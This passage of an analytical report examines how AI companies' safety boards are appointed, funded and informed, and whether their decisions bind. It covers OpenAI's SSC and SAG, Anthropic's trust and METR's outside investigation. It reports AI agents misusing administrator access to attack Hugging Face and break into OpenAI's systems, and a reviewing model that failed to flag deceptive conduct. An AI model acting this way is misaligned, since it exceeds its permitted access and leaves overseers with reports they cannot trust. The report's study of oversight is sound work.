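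He has kept his government job as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. He will recuse himself there from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This protects the government from his ties to OpenAI, but the agency also loses a leading specialist's help on the subject for which OpenAI wanted him.

### Nine directors on two boards

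The SSC is a committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace any of them at any time. But nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so dismissing the company's directors would require many of them to vote for their own removal.

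OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance" and keeps the mission and commercial success moving together. This argument has some merit, because directors who attend the company's meetings learn things that a separate board might hear late or never, and two boards with different members could spend much of their time arguing. The company's charter also requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. They must take annual training on their duties to each board.

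But it is hard for a director who has discussed a delay's effect on revenue at one meeting to consider only safety when deciding on that delay at another. Even a director acting in good faith may give revenue some weight, and people outside the room could not easily tell whether this had happened.

The agreement with the attorneys general addressed the overlap only modestly. Kolter, as chair of the SSC, would sit only on the Foundation's board and attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. At least one more director had to do the same within a year. Not For Private Gain complained in September 2026 that OpenAI had not yet named anyone. Christiano's appointment met the requirement about six weeks before the deadline, and he too became a non-voting observer on the company's board.

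*Our structure* had described an existing director moving to the Foundation's board alone, but OpenAI added someone new instead. It had also added the bank chiefs David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards in July, so the number of directors on both boards rose from seven out of eight in June to nine out of 11 in September. *OpenAI Report Card* calls the result the bare minimum that the agreement required. That is fair for the board as a whole, but the SSC has more separation from the company's board, because two of its probable five members, including the chair, have no seat there.

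The complaint about staff is more worrying. The SSC's members are part-time directors with other jobs, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation had hired people for grantmaking and general operations, but it had no chief executive. The campaign also cites Taylor's testimony in Musk v. Altman, in which he described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the question was whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, not oversight.

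OpenAI may have assigned staff to the SSC without announcing it, and Kolter testified at the same trial that the committee has delayed models. Still, a handful of directors without analysts can do little more than question the documents they receive. The Preparedness Framework entitles the SSC to demand reports from management, but the directors need to know which reports to request. Neither OpenAI nor the SSC has said whether the directors heard about the agents' message board in May or June, when the information would have been most useful.

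The restructuring agreements require the company to provide the Foundation with staff and resources free of charge. This could end the shortage but could also create a new dependence if the analysts checking the company's evidence are employees on loan from the company. It would help if the SSC chose these analysts and decided their pay and promotion. The contract governing this support is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it allows that.

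### Anthropic's trust, directors and scaling officer

The outside trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a majority of the company's board. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the trust. Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined in October, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, is also a trustee. Anthropic (2026) said in its announcement of Bernanke's appointment that the trustees hold no equity in the company and are independent of its management and investors.

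None of these four made a career in machine learning. They should be hard to intimidate, and Bernanke has more experience of institutions under stress than almost anyone. But they will need someone to explain what test results mean, and Anthropic employs the people best placed to do so.

Trust appointees did not hold a majority of Anthropic's board in the autumn of 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), describes a board of seven seats. Common shareholders elected the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, the company's chief executive and president, and preferred shareholders elected Yasmin Razavi. The Trust had filled three of its four seats, with Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. Shareholders and the Trust had therefore each chosen three directors, and the chief executive breaks ties. The Trust could gain a majority by filling its fourth seat,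 so the weakness is temporary, but the vacancy is odd in a structure designed to limit management's control.

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public would not change the Trust's seats but would strengthen the founders' control over the others. The seven co-founders would have 50.1% of the vote on the remaining directors, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Because the Trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and need not have an independent nominating committee. It has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, an insider, on its nominating committee.

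The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose two members are Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, and Liddell, a former White House official. The Trust elected both and can also remove its directors, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but it cannot directly dismiss the company's chief executive. Because the Trust controls these seats, the committee is more independent of management in how its members are appointed and removed than OpenAI's SSC, whose members belong to a board that includes Altman. The committee appears to have less technical knowledge than the SSC, which includes Kolter and Christiano.

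The trustees elect their own successors and serve one-year terms. Who could remove them is less clear, because the trust agreement is not public. In their post, loops presumes that a large majority of shareholders could dissolve the Trust. If so, the size of that majority and the grounds on which it could act would matter a great deal, since investors might lose patience with the trustees just when they were doing their job.

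Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) governs how the company assesses and reports severe risks, and a Responsible Scaling Officer inside the company puts it into practice. The officer is on the company's payroll and so is not financially independent of it, but can follow a model through months of training and testing in a way that no outside trustee could. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the board and the Trust must both approve when Anthropic's reason for proceeding is partly that its model adds little to the risk that competitors already create.

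### The four tests applied

The table compares the bodies described so far. "Presumably" marks an inference from a body's structure.

| Body | Who appoints | Who pays | Who controls information | Who can remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's SAG | The chief executive or a delegate | OpenAI | OpenAI's staff, with outside opinions optional | Management, at least by not renewing a one-year term |
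| OpenAI's SSC | The Foundation's board, presumably | The company must supply the Foundation's staff and resources | Management, though the SSC can demand reports | The Foundation's board, presumably |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Management, presumably | Anthropic | Anthropic's staff, presumably | Management, presumably |
| Anthropic's safety and risk committee | The Trust elects both members to the board | Anthropic, presumably | Management, presumably | The Trust |
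| Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees | Unclear, but trustees hold no equity in Anthropic | Management, presumably | Unclear, as the trust agreement is not public |
| Meta's Oversight Board | A formation committee, then the board itself | A company funded by a trust that Meta funds | Meta, presumably | The board's membership committee recommends removals |
| DeepMind's and Microsoft's committees, as of 2023 | The company, presumably | The company, presumably | The company's staff, presumably | The company, presumably |

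The bodies differ most in who appoints their members, but they all rely mainly on the company under review for information. A company could therefore let outsiders appoint every member and still have considerable influence over the body's conclusions.

### Insiders and outsiders

Schuett and colleagues describe a trade-off in choosing between employees and outsiders as board members. Employees have contacts across the company, understand how it works and can get information quickly. But they find it harder to play an adversarial role, have less protection if they argue for unwelcome measures, and sit on boards that management can disband. Outsiders take longer to learn what is happening in the company, but they are freer to object, and a contract can oblige the company to follow their decisions.

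At OpenAI, Mira Murati could check what she had heard about GPT-4 Turbo by asking a colleague, whereas an outside director might not have known there was anything to ask. But insiders at a large company don't always know what is happening there, as with the OpenAI leaders who had not heard of the agents' message board.

Freedom to object also depends partly on money. The nine outside members who resigned from Axon's board each gave up perhaps $15,000 a year but kept their careers. An AI company's safety lead who resigned over a launch might lose a salary, shares and the chance to influence the next model. The Axon resignations, however, effectively ended the board, and the council that Axon later set up gives feedback on only a limited number of products.

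Former insiders look like a good compromise, though they have drawbacks. Christiano knows how OpenAI trains models and no longer depends on it for a career. But he left in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the company has changed a great deal since. He also helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. That expertise is valuable, but he may not be the best critic of a method he helped create.

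Combining insiders and outsiders may work better than searching for people who have both qualities. Schuett and colleagues suggest that board members could attend research teams' meetings, and that a board could invite a safety engineer to help interpret an outside audit. Insiders would explain the evidence and answer questions, and outsiders would decide. This would help only if the outsiders could choose which engineers to hear from. In the clinic's spreadsheet case, they would want to question anyone who had argued for testing two agents together, as well as the manager who had left the test out.

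### The director who is also a customer

An outside expert can pass all four tests and still have a reason to favour a launch. Vélez founded and runs Nubank, the largest digital bank in Latin America, and Vince heads BNY, an American financial services company. The OpenAI Foundation chose them for their experience leading global institutions through technological change. OpenAI's website profiles both companies as customers, which Not For Private Gain describes as a possible conflict of interest.

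Neither man depends on OpenAI for his income, and a large customer can disagree with a supplier more comfortably than an employee can with a boss. Customers also suffer when a product fails. If a bookkeeping agent had put a bank's client records on a public website, the bank's chief executive would be more likely than most directors to insist that uploads stay off until a retrained agent had passed its tests.

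But suppose the bank has spent a year building its customer service around OpenAI's next model, and the SSC wants to hold that model back for three months because it might help criminals attack power stations. The bank would share the losses from a delay that mostly benefited other people. Its chief executive might still vote for the delay, but the power company's customers would have good reason to prefer a director with no stake in the release date.

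Stakes in suppliers create a similar problem. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, D'Angelo holds personal equity in the AI chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general. Inside Philanthropy noted that he was still on the SSC in the summer of 2026. A long pause in training could reduce demand for Cerebras's chips, though his stake does not show that he has ever judged a model too leniently.

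Barring everyone with such ties would be too strict, because OpenAI has so many customers and partners that the rule would exclude much of the business world and many people who understand the technology. The restructuring agreements require a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but they let its board decide whether an outside relationship compromises a director's independence. Under a narrow definition that rules out only employees and managers, every director except Altman is independent.

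Judging the conflict case by case makes more sense. A bank's chief executive could take part in reviewing the clinic's leak but withdraw from deciding when to release a model the bank is waiting for. For that to work, the other directors need to know how much the bank spends and what it plans to build, and the public needs to know at least that the rule exists. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI published protocols on conflict disclosures and cool-off periods for the outside organisations that now assess its safety work, but according to Not For Private Gain, it has not disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy for directors.

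A member's withdrawal also weakens a small committee more than a large one. If one member of a five-person committee steps aside, four people can still debate the decision. Anthropic's safety and risk committee has two members, so if Novartis were waiting for a new model and the other member withdrew, Liddell would have to review the model alone.

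## How boards decide and whether their decisions bind

Suppose one of a committee's five directors recuses herself because her bank is waiting for the model under review, and the other four split evenly over whether to stop its release. The tie blocks the release if the committee must approve it, but the release goes ahead if management has already approved it and the committee must vote to stop it.

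Besides the voting rule, the outcome of a review depends on the standard of proof, meaning who must show what and how convincingly. In the dispute over the clinic's bookkeeping agent, either the head of product must show that uploads are safe or the head of safety must show that they are dangerous, and whoever has that burden is more likely to lose. It also matters whether the decision is binding. The review is only advisory if the chief executive can switch uploads back on the morning after the head of safety wins the argument.

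### From test results to a launch decision

OpenAI sets out its procedure in the Preparedness Framework of April 2025. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of the document dates back to 2023, and models are now approaching or reaching its most serious thresholds. OpenAI has promised a new version, but it does not seem to have appeared by early December. The company's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 still refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI governs deployment.

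OpenAI designed the procedure only for severe harm, which it defines as either the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A leak of four hundred patients' names is far less severe, so the argument over the bookkeeping agent would probably never reach the SAG through this procedure.

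When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the SAG makes the final decision. This is one of the few questions the group can settle by itself. Mira Murati had to check with a colleague whether GPT-4 Turbo was really exempt from review, which a similar rule might have made unnecessary.

Staff run automated tests on each covered model and compare the scores with levels they set in advance. They put the results in a Capabilities Report, along with anything that should affect how the SAG interprets them. The SAG may then decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. It may also ask for a "deep dive", such as attacks by human experts or a laboratory study.

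A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of risk with no ready precedent. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards for a High model before release. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

Once a model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways in which severe harm could come about, match each with a safeguard, give evidence of how well the safeguards work, and assess the risk that remains. The SAG then has three options:

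- It can find that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and recommend deployment.
- It can ask for more evidence about how well the safeguards work.
- It can find the safeguards insufficient, and recommend better ones or different conditions of release.

They do not include a flat recommendation against ever releasing the model. OpenAI also wants the group's requests to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This discourages pointless testing, but it also means the safety reviewers are expected to consider disruption to the launch, which many others at the company already consider.

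The recommendation goes to the chief executive or a designee, who makes the go or no-go decision and accepts the remaining risk. The SSC can review that decision, and the board may reverse it or order a different course. For European purposes, the directors of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, also oversee systemic risk.

### The filibuster rule and the power to halt

OpenAI states that the SAG cannot "filibuster", because management may decide without the group's participation. The group therefore cannot keep delaying a decision by asking for one test after another. The rule also lets executives withdraw a dangerous model without waiting for a meeting.

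But the rule applies to launches as well as emergencies, so an executive who expects an unwelcome recommendation could launch before receiving it. Emergencies hardly justify such a broad exemption, since the framework already has a fast track for urgent cases. OpenAI could have kept most of the benefit by setting the SAG a deadline for reviewing launches, perhaps ten days, and letting executives order shutdowns at any time.

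The SSC has more power than the April 2025 text describes. Under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of Delaware and California that October, the committee can require mitigation measures, including halting a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit one. This power is binding, and OpenAI presumably cannot weaken it without the attorneys general's agreement. Management, by contrast, makes the final decision on changes to the Preparedness Framework after hearing the SAG's recommendation.

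The weak point is that the framework does not require a launch to wait for the SSC's review. OpenAI can roll back a hosted model worldwide, but it cannot retrieve weapon-making instructions that someone has already saved. The power to halt a release is therefore much more useful if the directors hear about a disputed release beforehand, but the framework leaves it to them to ask about one.

### What somebody has to prove

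OpenAI wrote in May 2026 that it had treated models as over a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It applied the same standard in August to Astra, then an upcoming model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that, after expert assessments and a few days of tests, the company could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

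More than three weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* stated that the model did meet the threshold, the first of the company's models to do so. If OpenAI had waited for proof before applying stronger controls, Astra could have spent those weeks under weaker ones. However, the company describes acting before proof as an example of its caution and has not promised to do so every time.

The standard for safeguards is vaguer. The burden of proof is still on those who want to deploy, because the SAG must be "confident" that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI attaches no number to either term. Two members could agree that a determined attacker gets past a filter once in every 200 attempts and still disagree about whether that is sufficient. Such vagueness favours whoever decides last, because a chief executive can accept a risk without contradicting any figure.

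The rule for Critical models looks firmer, but OpenAI itself specifies the safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, and it must halt further development only until it has done so. With Astra, it announced stricter controls at the same time as its finding, paused the work that didn't meet them and continued the rest. That may well comply with the text, but nobody outside management had to agree that the new controls were good enough. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but apparently did not.

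OpenAI's strictest standard of proof is its 30-minute rule for alarms during training and testing. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff must pause a run unless they can conclusively disprove a top-priority alert. A company can accept such a demanding rule more easily for pauses than for launches, because a mistaken pause may waste only hours of computing, while mistakenly refusing a launch may cost a quarter's revenue.

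After release, the burden of persuasion shifts from the company's staff towards its critics. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will revisit its written case for accepting a model's risks if it has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined that case. A serious incident might qualify, but the clinic's bookkeeper would have to get past the support desk and then persuade someone that one leaked spreadsheet undermined the reasoning behind the release. OpenAI also considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, though it may skip the update if a more capable model is due within a month.

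### Five members and one release

Neither of OpenAI's frameworks specifies a voting rule for the SSC or how much weight the SAG's chair should give the other members' views. A simple calculation shows how much such rules can matter.

Imagine a board of five. Each member objects to a dangerous release with probability 0.7 and to a safe one with probability 0.2, so everybody is competent but fallible. Assume too that members are equally skilled, reach their judgements independently, vote as they judge, and object just as readily whatever the voting rule. If *p* is the probability that one member objects, the probability that at least three of the five object is:

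P(stop) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The three terms cover exactly three, four and five objections, and the 10 is the number of ways to choose three objectors from five people. The sum is 0.837 when *p* = 0.7 and 0.058 when *p* = 0.2, so a majority rule stops 84% of dangerous releases and 6% of safe ones. Both results are better than those from trusting a single member.

If one objection is enough to block a release, the chance of blocking it becomes 1 − (1 − p)⁵, because the release goes ahead only when none of the five members objects. The board then stops 99.8% of dangerous releases, but also 67% of safe ones.

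Whether the one-objection rule is better than the majority rule depends on how common and how harmful dangerous releases are. If 10 out of 100 releases are dangerous, the one-objection rule stops about 1.6 more dangerous releases than the majority rule, but also 55 more safe ones, or roughly 34 unnecessary stops for each additional dangerous release stopped. Few companies would accept that ratio to prevent another leaked spreadsheet, but it could be acceptable for a model that might help someone shut down a power grid.

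Independence is the least realistic assumption. Members read the same reports, and some may defer to whoever knows most about the subject. Suppose that in half of all cases everyone adopts the view of one member, who is no more reliable than the rest. Under the majority rule, the board then stops a dangerous release with probability ½ × 0.837 + ½ × 0.7, or about 77%. The table gives the results for each rule.

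| Objections needed to stop a release | Dangerous releases stopped | Safe releases stopped | Dangerous releases stopped, if all follow one member half the time | Safe releases stopped, if all follow one member half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 84% | 6% | 77% | 13% |
| Two | 97% | 26% | 83% | 23% |
| One | 99.8% | 67% | 85% | 44% |

Deference weakens the rule that looked safest, which lets any member stop a release, more than it weakens the others. That power is of little use if the members have all adopted the same opinion. When members defer, moving from a majority rule to a single-objection rule raises the share of dangerous releases stopped by only eight percentage points, compared with 16 when they don't.

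Shared evidence could be a worse problem than deference to a colleague. If the engineers never tested two agents together and the report leaves this out, all five members may approve the release for the same bad reason, whatever the voting rule. Members might also be more reluctant to object if they knew that one objection would stop a launch. The figures for the one-objection rule are therefore probably too high for both safe and dangerous releases.

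The same arithmetic applies to the four directors left after their colleague withdrew. If three of the four must object to stop a release, they stop 65% of dangerous releases and 3% of safe ones. If a tie is enough, they stop 92% of dangerous releases and 18% of safe ones. A committee that often loses a member to conflicts of interest should decide in advance whether a tie stops a release.

At the SAG, a chair who always followed the majority would match the 84% in the table, and one who always followed a private opinion would reach 70%. Management can also reject the advice. If executives accepted four out of five recommendations to stop, whether or not the danger was real, majority rule would prevent only 67% of dangerous releases, slightly fewer than if one member made a binding decision.

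### Vetoes over training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that several senior managers should each be able to veto a frontier reinforcement learning training run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Staff would write a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the run is acceptably safe, and the managers would review it. The suggested reviewers include a research lead or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

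With the probabilities used above, three independent vetoes would stop 97% of dangerous runs and 49% of safe ones. But a research lead who wants the run to go ahead may never object, which would leave two effective vetoes and lower the figures to 91% and 36%. OpenAI's guidelines try to make such managers more careful by holding them responsible, including in their performance reviews, for the safety case and for the response to any incident. How well that works will depend on whether their bosses value a cancelled run as highly as a successful one.

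The proposed reviewers are all senior people at the same company. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the vetoes but would ideally extend them to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that they are not concentrated at one level of management. The obvious drawback of giving technical staff a veto is that a large company will nearly always employ someone who objects. But a junior researcher who ran the tests is less likely than a vice president to share the executives' blind spots.

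The guidelines also call for dissents in the form of pre-mortems, in which people imagine that a project has failed and work out why. This might help as much as another veto, because it makes disagreement part of the job. Boards could get a similar benefit by having members write down their views before hearing anyone else's, which would at least make it harder for all of them to follow one colleague.

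OpenAI's proposal covers only reinforcement learning. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, notes that it does not apply to internal or external deployment. If the company adopted the guidelines in full and left its other rules unchanged, the head of safety could stop a training run but could only advise against releasing the resulting model. One defense of this difference is that OpenAI's models caused their most serious known incident before release, but a released model reaches far more people.

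OpenAI describes full safety cases as a goal and concedes that matching the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because models behave in new ways as they become more capable. A manager with a veto may therefore have to judge a safety case before anyone has worked out what standards it should meet.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, Anthropic also left the main decisions to executives. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were adequate. If they decided to deploy the model, they informed the directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. This gave the directors and trustees a chance to object, but Anthropic did not need their consent.

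Version 3, which took effect in 2026, requires both bodies to consent at least when Anthropic justifies going ahead by citing the risk that competitors already create. Anthropic must also make its case in periodic Risk Reports on the dangers of its models and the measures against them.

The argument that a competitor is less careful deserves special treatment because every company can make it, including that competitor. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards in response to a rival's dangerous release only if it has rigorously confirmed the facts, judges that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledges the change publicly, and stays more protective than the rival.

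OpenAI's conditions are stricter on substance, but its own staff judge whether it has met them. Anthropic's rule is easier to check because it depends only on whether the board and the Trust approved. Those approvals are not fully independent, since the Trust is entitled to elect most of the board, and trustees may be slow to conclude that a director they chose for good judgement has judged badly.

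Google DeepMind appears to give an internal body binding power. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework set "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards. Once a model reaches one of these levels, the company is to make it generally available only after the appropriate corporate governance body finds the safety case adequate. A September 2025 revision extended such reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

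The body's finding is therefore a condition of release, whereas the SAG's is a recommendation. But the 2025 text did not specify which body would be appropriate in a given case, and its examples are all councils at Google or Google DeepMind. If executives can choose the council or replace its members, the difference from OpenAI's system may be smaller in practice than in the written policies.

### When advice is enough

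There is an argument that a review board matters only if its decisions are binding. Advice changes nothing when executives already agree with it, and they can ignore it when they don't. An adviser who resigns in protest doesn't stop the release, and the company loses the person most worried about the model.

That argument overlooks the advisers' influence on people who are undecided. It also assumes that executives can reject advice without consequences. If an executive rejects published advice and an accident follows, journalists, regulators and the victims' lawyers will quote the warning. The National Transportation Safety Board gets much of its influence from publishing its recommendations. Advice can bind in practice when outsiders know what it was and can hold executives accountable for ignoring it.

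OpenAI's arrangements only partly meet those conditions. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish test results and its reasons for deploying, subject to redactions, but it does not promise to publish the SAG's recommendation. Management could therefore overrule the group and publish a persuasive justification without outsiders learning of the disagreement.

The advice is harder to hide inside the company because OpenAI documents the SAG's reasoning, and employees and the SSC can ask about it. A chief executive who overruled the group would have to face colleagues who ran the tests, some of whom could easily get jobs at a competitor, and this may be a stronger restraint than bad press.

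The law can also make companies' voluntary promises enforceable. California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties if they do not. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported in September that the Midas Project, a watchdog, was accusing OpenAI of violating this requirement by not publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control. This is an accusation and not a ruling, but it was possible only because OpenAI had made the commitment public.

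The same law gives little force to the SAG's advice in a particular case. OpenAI's rules allow management to reject a recommendation, so a chief executive who does so has complied with them. The company could change this and still keep the final decision by promising to tell the SSC before any launch that goes against the SAG's advice, and to tell the public soon afterwards. Disclosing only that the SAG had recommended against release would give a bioterrorist no useful information.

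Publication could make the SAG's advice less candid. Its members, who depend on management for reappointment, may soften a recommendation if its rejection would embarrass their boss. The chair might negotiate in private until the advice matched what the executives already wanted. Outsiders would then see a company that always followed its advisers, but could not tell whether the advisers had persuaded the executives or deferred to them.

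How much binding power a board needs depends largely on whether the company can undo the decision. If the head of product switches uploads back on too early, embarrassment and a second leak will probably make the company reverse the decision, and the harm to patients, though real, will be limited. But public criticism comes only after a launch, so for a model that could help kill thousands of people, somebody needs the power to stop the release beforehand and enough information to know when to use it.

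OpenAI's leaders have since suggested that the whole industry should carry the burden of proof. According to the Greek technology outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, argue that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. The test at the first level would focus on whether people can still monitor what the model does. They argue that common standards would keep careful companies from falling behind careless ones.

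Altman and Brockman would set the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published scores with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments might play.

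## External panels and investigators

AI companies sometimes let outsiders check a claim or investigate an incident. An external panel is a group of outsiders who examine a company's models, incidents or safety practices, for years or for a single case.

What a panel can find and report depends on who chooses its questions, evidence and timetable, and who decides what it may publish. The company can control all four even when every panel member is an outsider. Suppose the company behind the clinic's bookkeeping agent invites three professors to look into the leaked spreadsheet. It asks them only whether the agent disobeyed its instructions, gives them two days and one customer's logs, and keeps the right to edit their report. Even if the professors are brilliant and honest, they will probably never learn that the agent did the same thing to eleven other customers.

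### Google's council and Axon's board

Google's 2019 advisory council could only give advice. The company planned four meetings that year, on subjects such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning, but the council ended before it ever met, partly because of staff petitions. One petition, which drew more than 2,000 signatures, opposed the inclusion of Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender rights and immigration.

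In 2019 Axon's ethics board advised against putting facial recognition on police body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 a majority of the board opposed even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Axon soon announced a plan to put such drones in schools, after a gunman had killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas.

The board could not make Axon consult it, but its members could object in public, and they did so before most of them resigned. The publicity led Axon to pause the project within days, which a year of private advice had not done, but the board could use resignation as pressure only once.

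### Three investigators at OpenAI

The most detailed public record of an outside investigation at an AI company is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the Hugging Face attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, investigating an incident in which agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

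OpenAI chose the period that the investigators could examine, June 26 to July 13. It said that a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory, the package store that the agents misused, on June 26, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on July 13. METR found support for the end date in the transcripts, but its terms did not allow it to check the start date. The period left out the first warning signs in May and the days after July 13, when agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems.

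The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they worked together. Six closely resembled questions METR had proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. That question was worth asking, although a company may also benefit from attributing some of the behaviour to a badly designed test.

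The exclusions mattered more. The investigators could not assess whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans for repair were also out of scope. The investigators could therefore explain a great deal about the agents, but could not judge whether managers should have restarted the evaluations in July. The extent of the security breach was also excluded, and was left to OpenAI and advisers it chose, such as the security company CrowdStrike, whose help OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in a July update.

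METR had proposed a fuller investigation the day before it agreed to these terms. The table compares that proposal, as summarised in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, with what the investigators got.

| What METR proposed | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the activity |
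| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, covering most of the relevant activity |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, as training was out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

OpenAI said its own researchers could not run the main model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it also prevented anyone from testing how the model would behave in slightly different conditions.

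The investigation would have been much weaker if it had lasted only the two days originally planned. On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out gaps in this set, and on the third visit the company supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler and broader search, which overlapped with the first set. The investigators could then trace a random sample of messages back to the transcripts, and they concluded that they had the great majority of the relevant activity. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back, but it had no obligation to do so.

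### Free credits and a model investigating itself

METR took no payment from OpenAI, in line with its usual policy. It accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models and estimated that it used about $400,000 worth. The credits covered computing, not salaries. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it could presumably have survived without the credits.

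The investigators' use of the credits is more of a problem. Three people could not read all the transcripts in six days, because most were very long, often many millions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). They used GPT-5.6 Sol agents for much of the reading, although GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. They did not catch it lying, but they could not rule that out.

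The investigators tried to check the model's work by hand, though the material was hard to follow and the analysis ran to well over a thousand pages. The timetable affected the quality of the evidence as well as the amount, because a longer investigation could have used more human readers or compared results from several companies' models.

### The right to redact

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other information that was not already public. The two sides looked for wording to describe each removal, and the report opens with a statement that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the report's conclusions. This is a useful safeguard because readers at least know that the investigators did not think OpenAI had removed anything essential without notice.

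The evidence in the private version included more than 100 excerpts from the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, so the authors paraphrased some of the others. In response to OpenAI's comments on the draft, the authors also made corrections and revised its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone.

METR acknowledges in a footnote that it knew its work might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in future, and that this affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. It stands by its substantive claims.

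It is hard to know how much difference this made, because readers can see where OpenAI removed a number but not where an author softened the wording. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, similarly acknowledged that relationships with the companies had influenced METR's choices. The study's terms also let a company withdraw without public notice.

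This is different from deference as defined earlier, because the investigators tested the engineers' explanations rather than accepting them on trust, and asked for more data when the first set was inadequate. Their difficulty was that they wanted to come back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, makes the general point in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that evaluators have privileged access and know that they give something up for it.

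It is fair to object to calling this investigation independent, because OpenAI invited the investigators, set the dates, supplied the data and could redact the report. It could also choose not to invite them next time.

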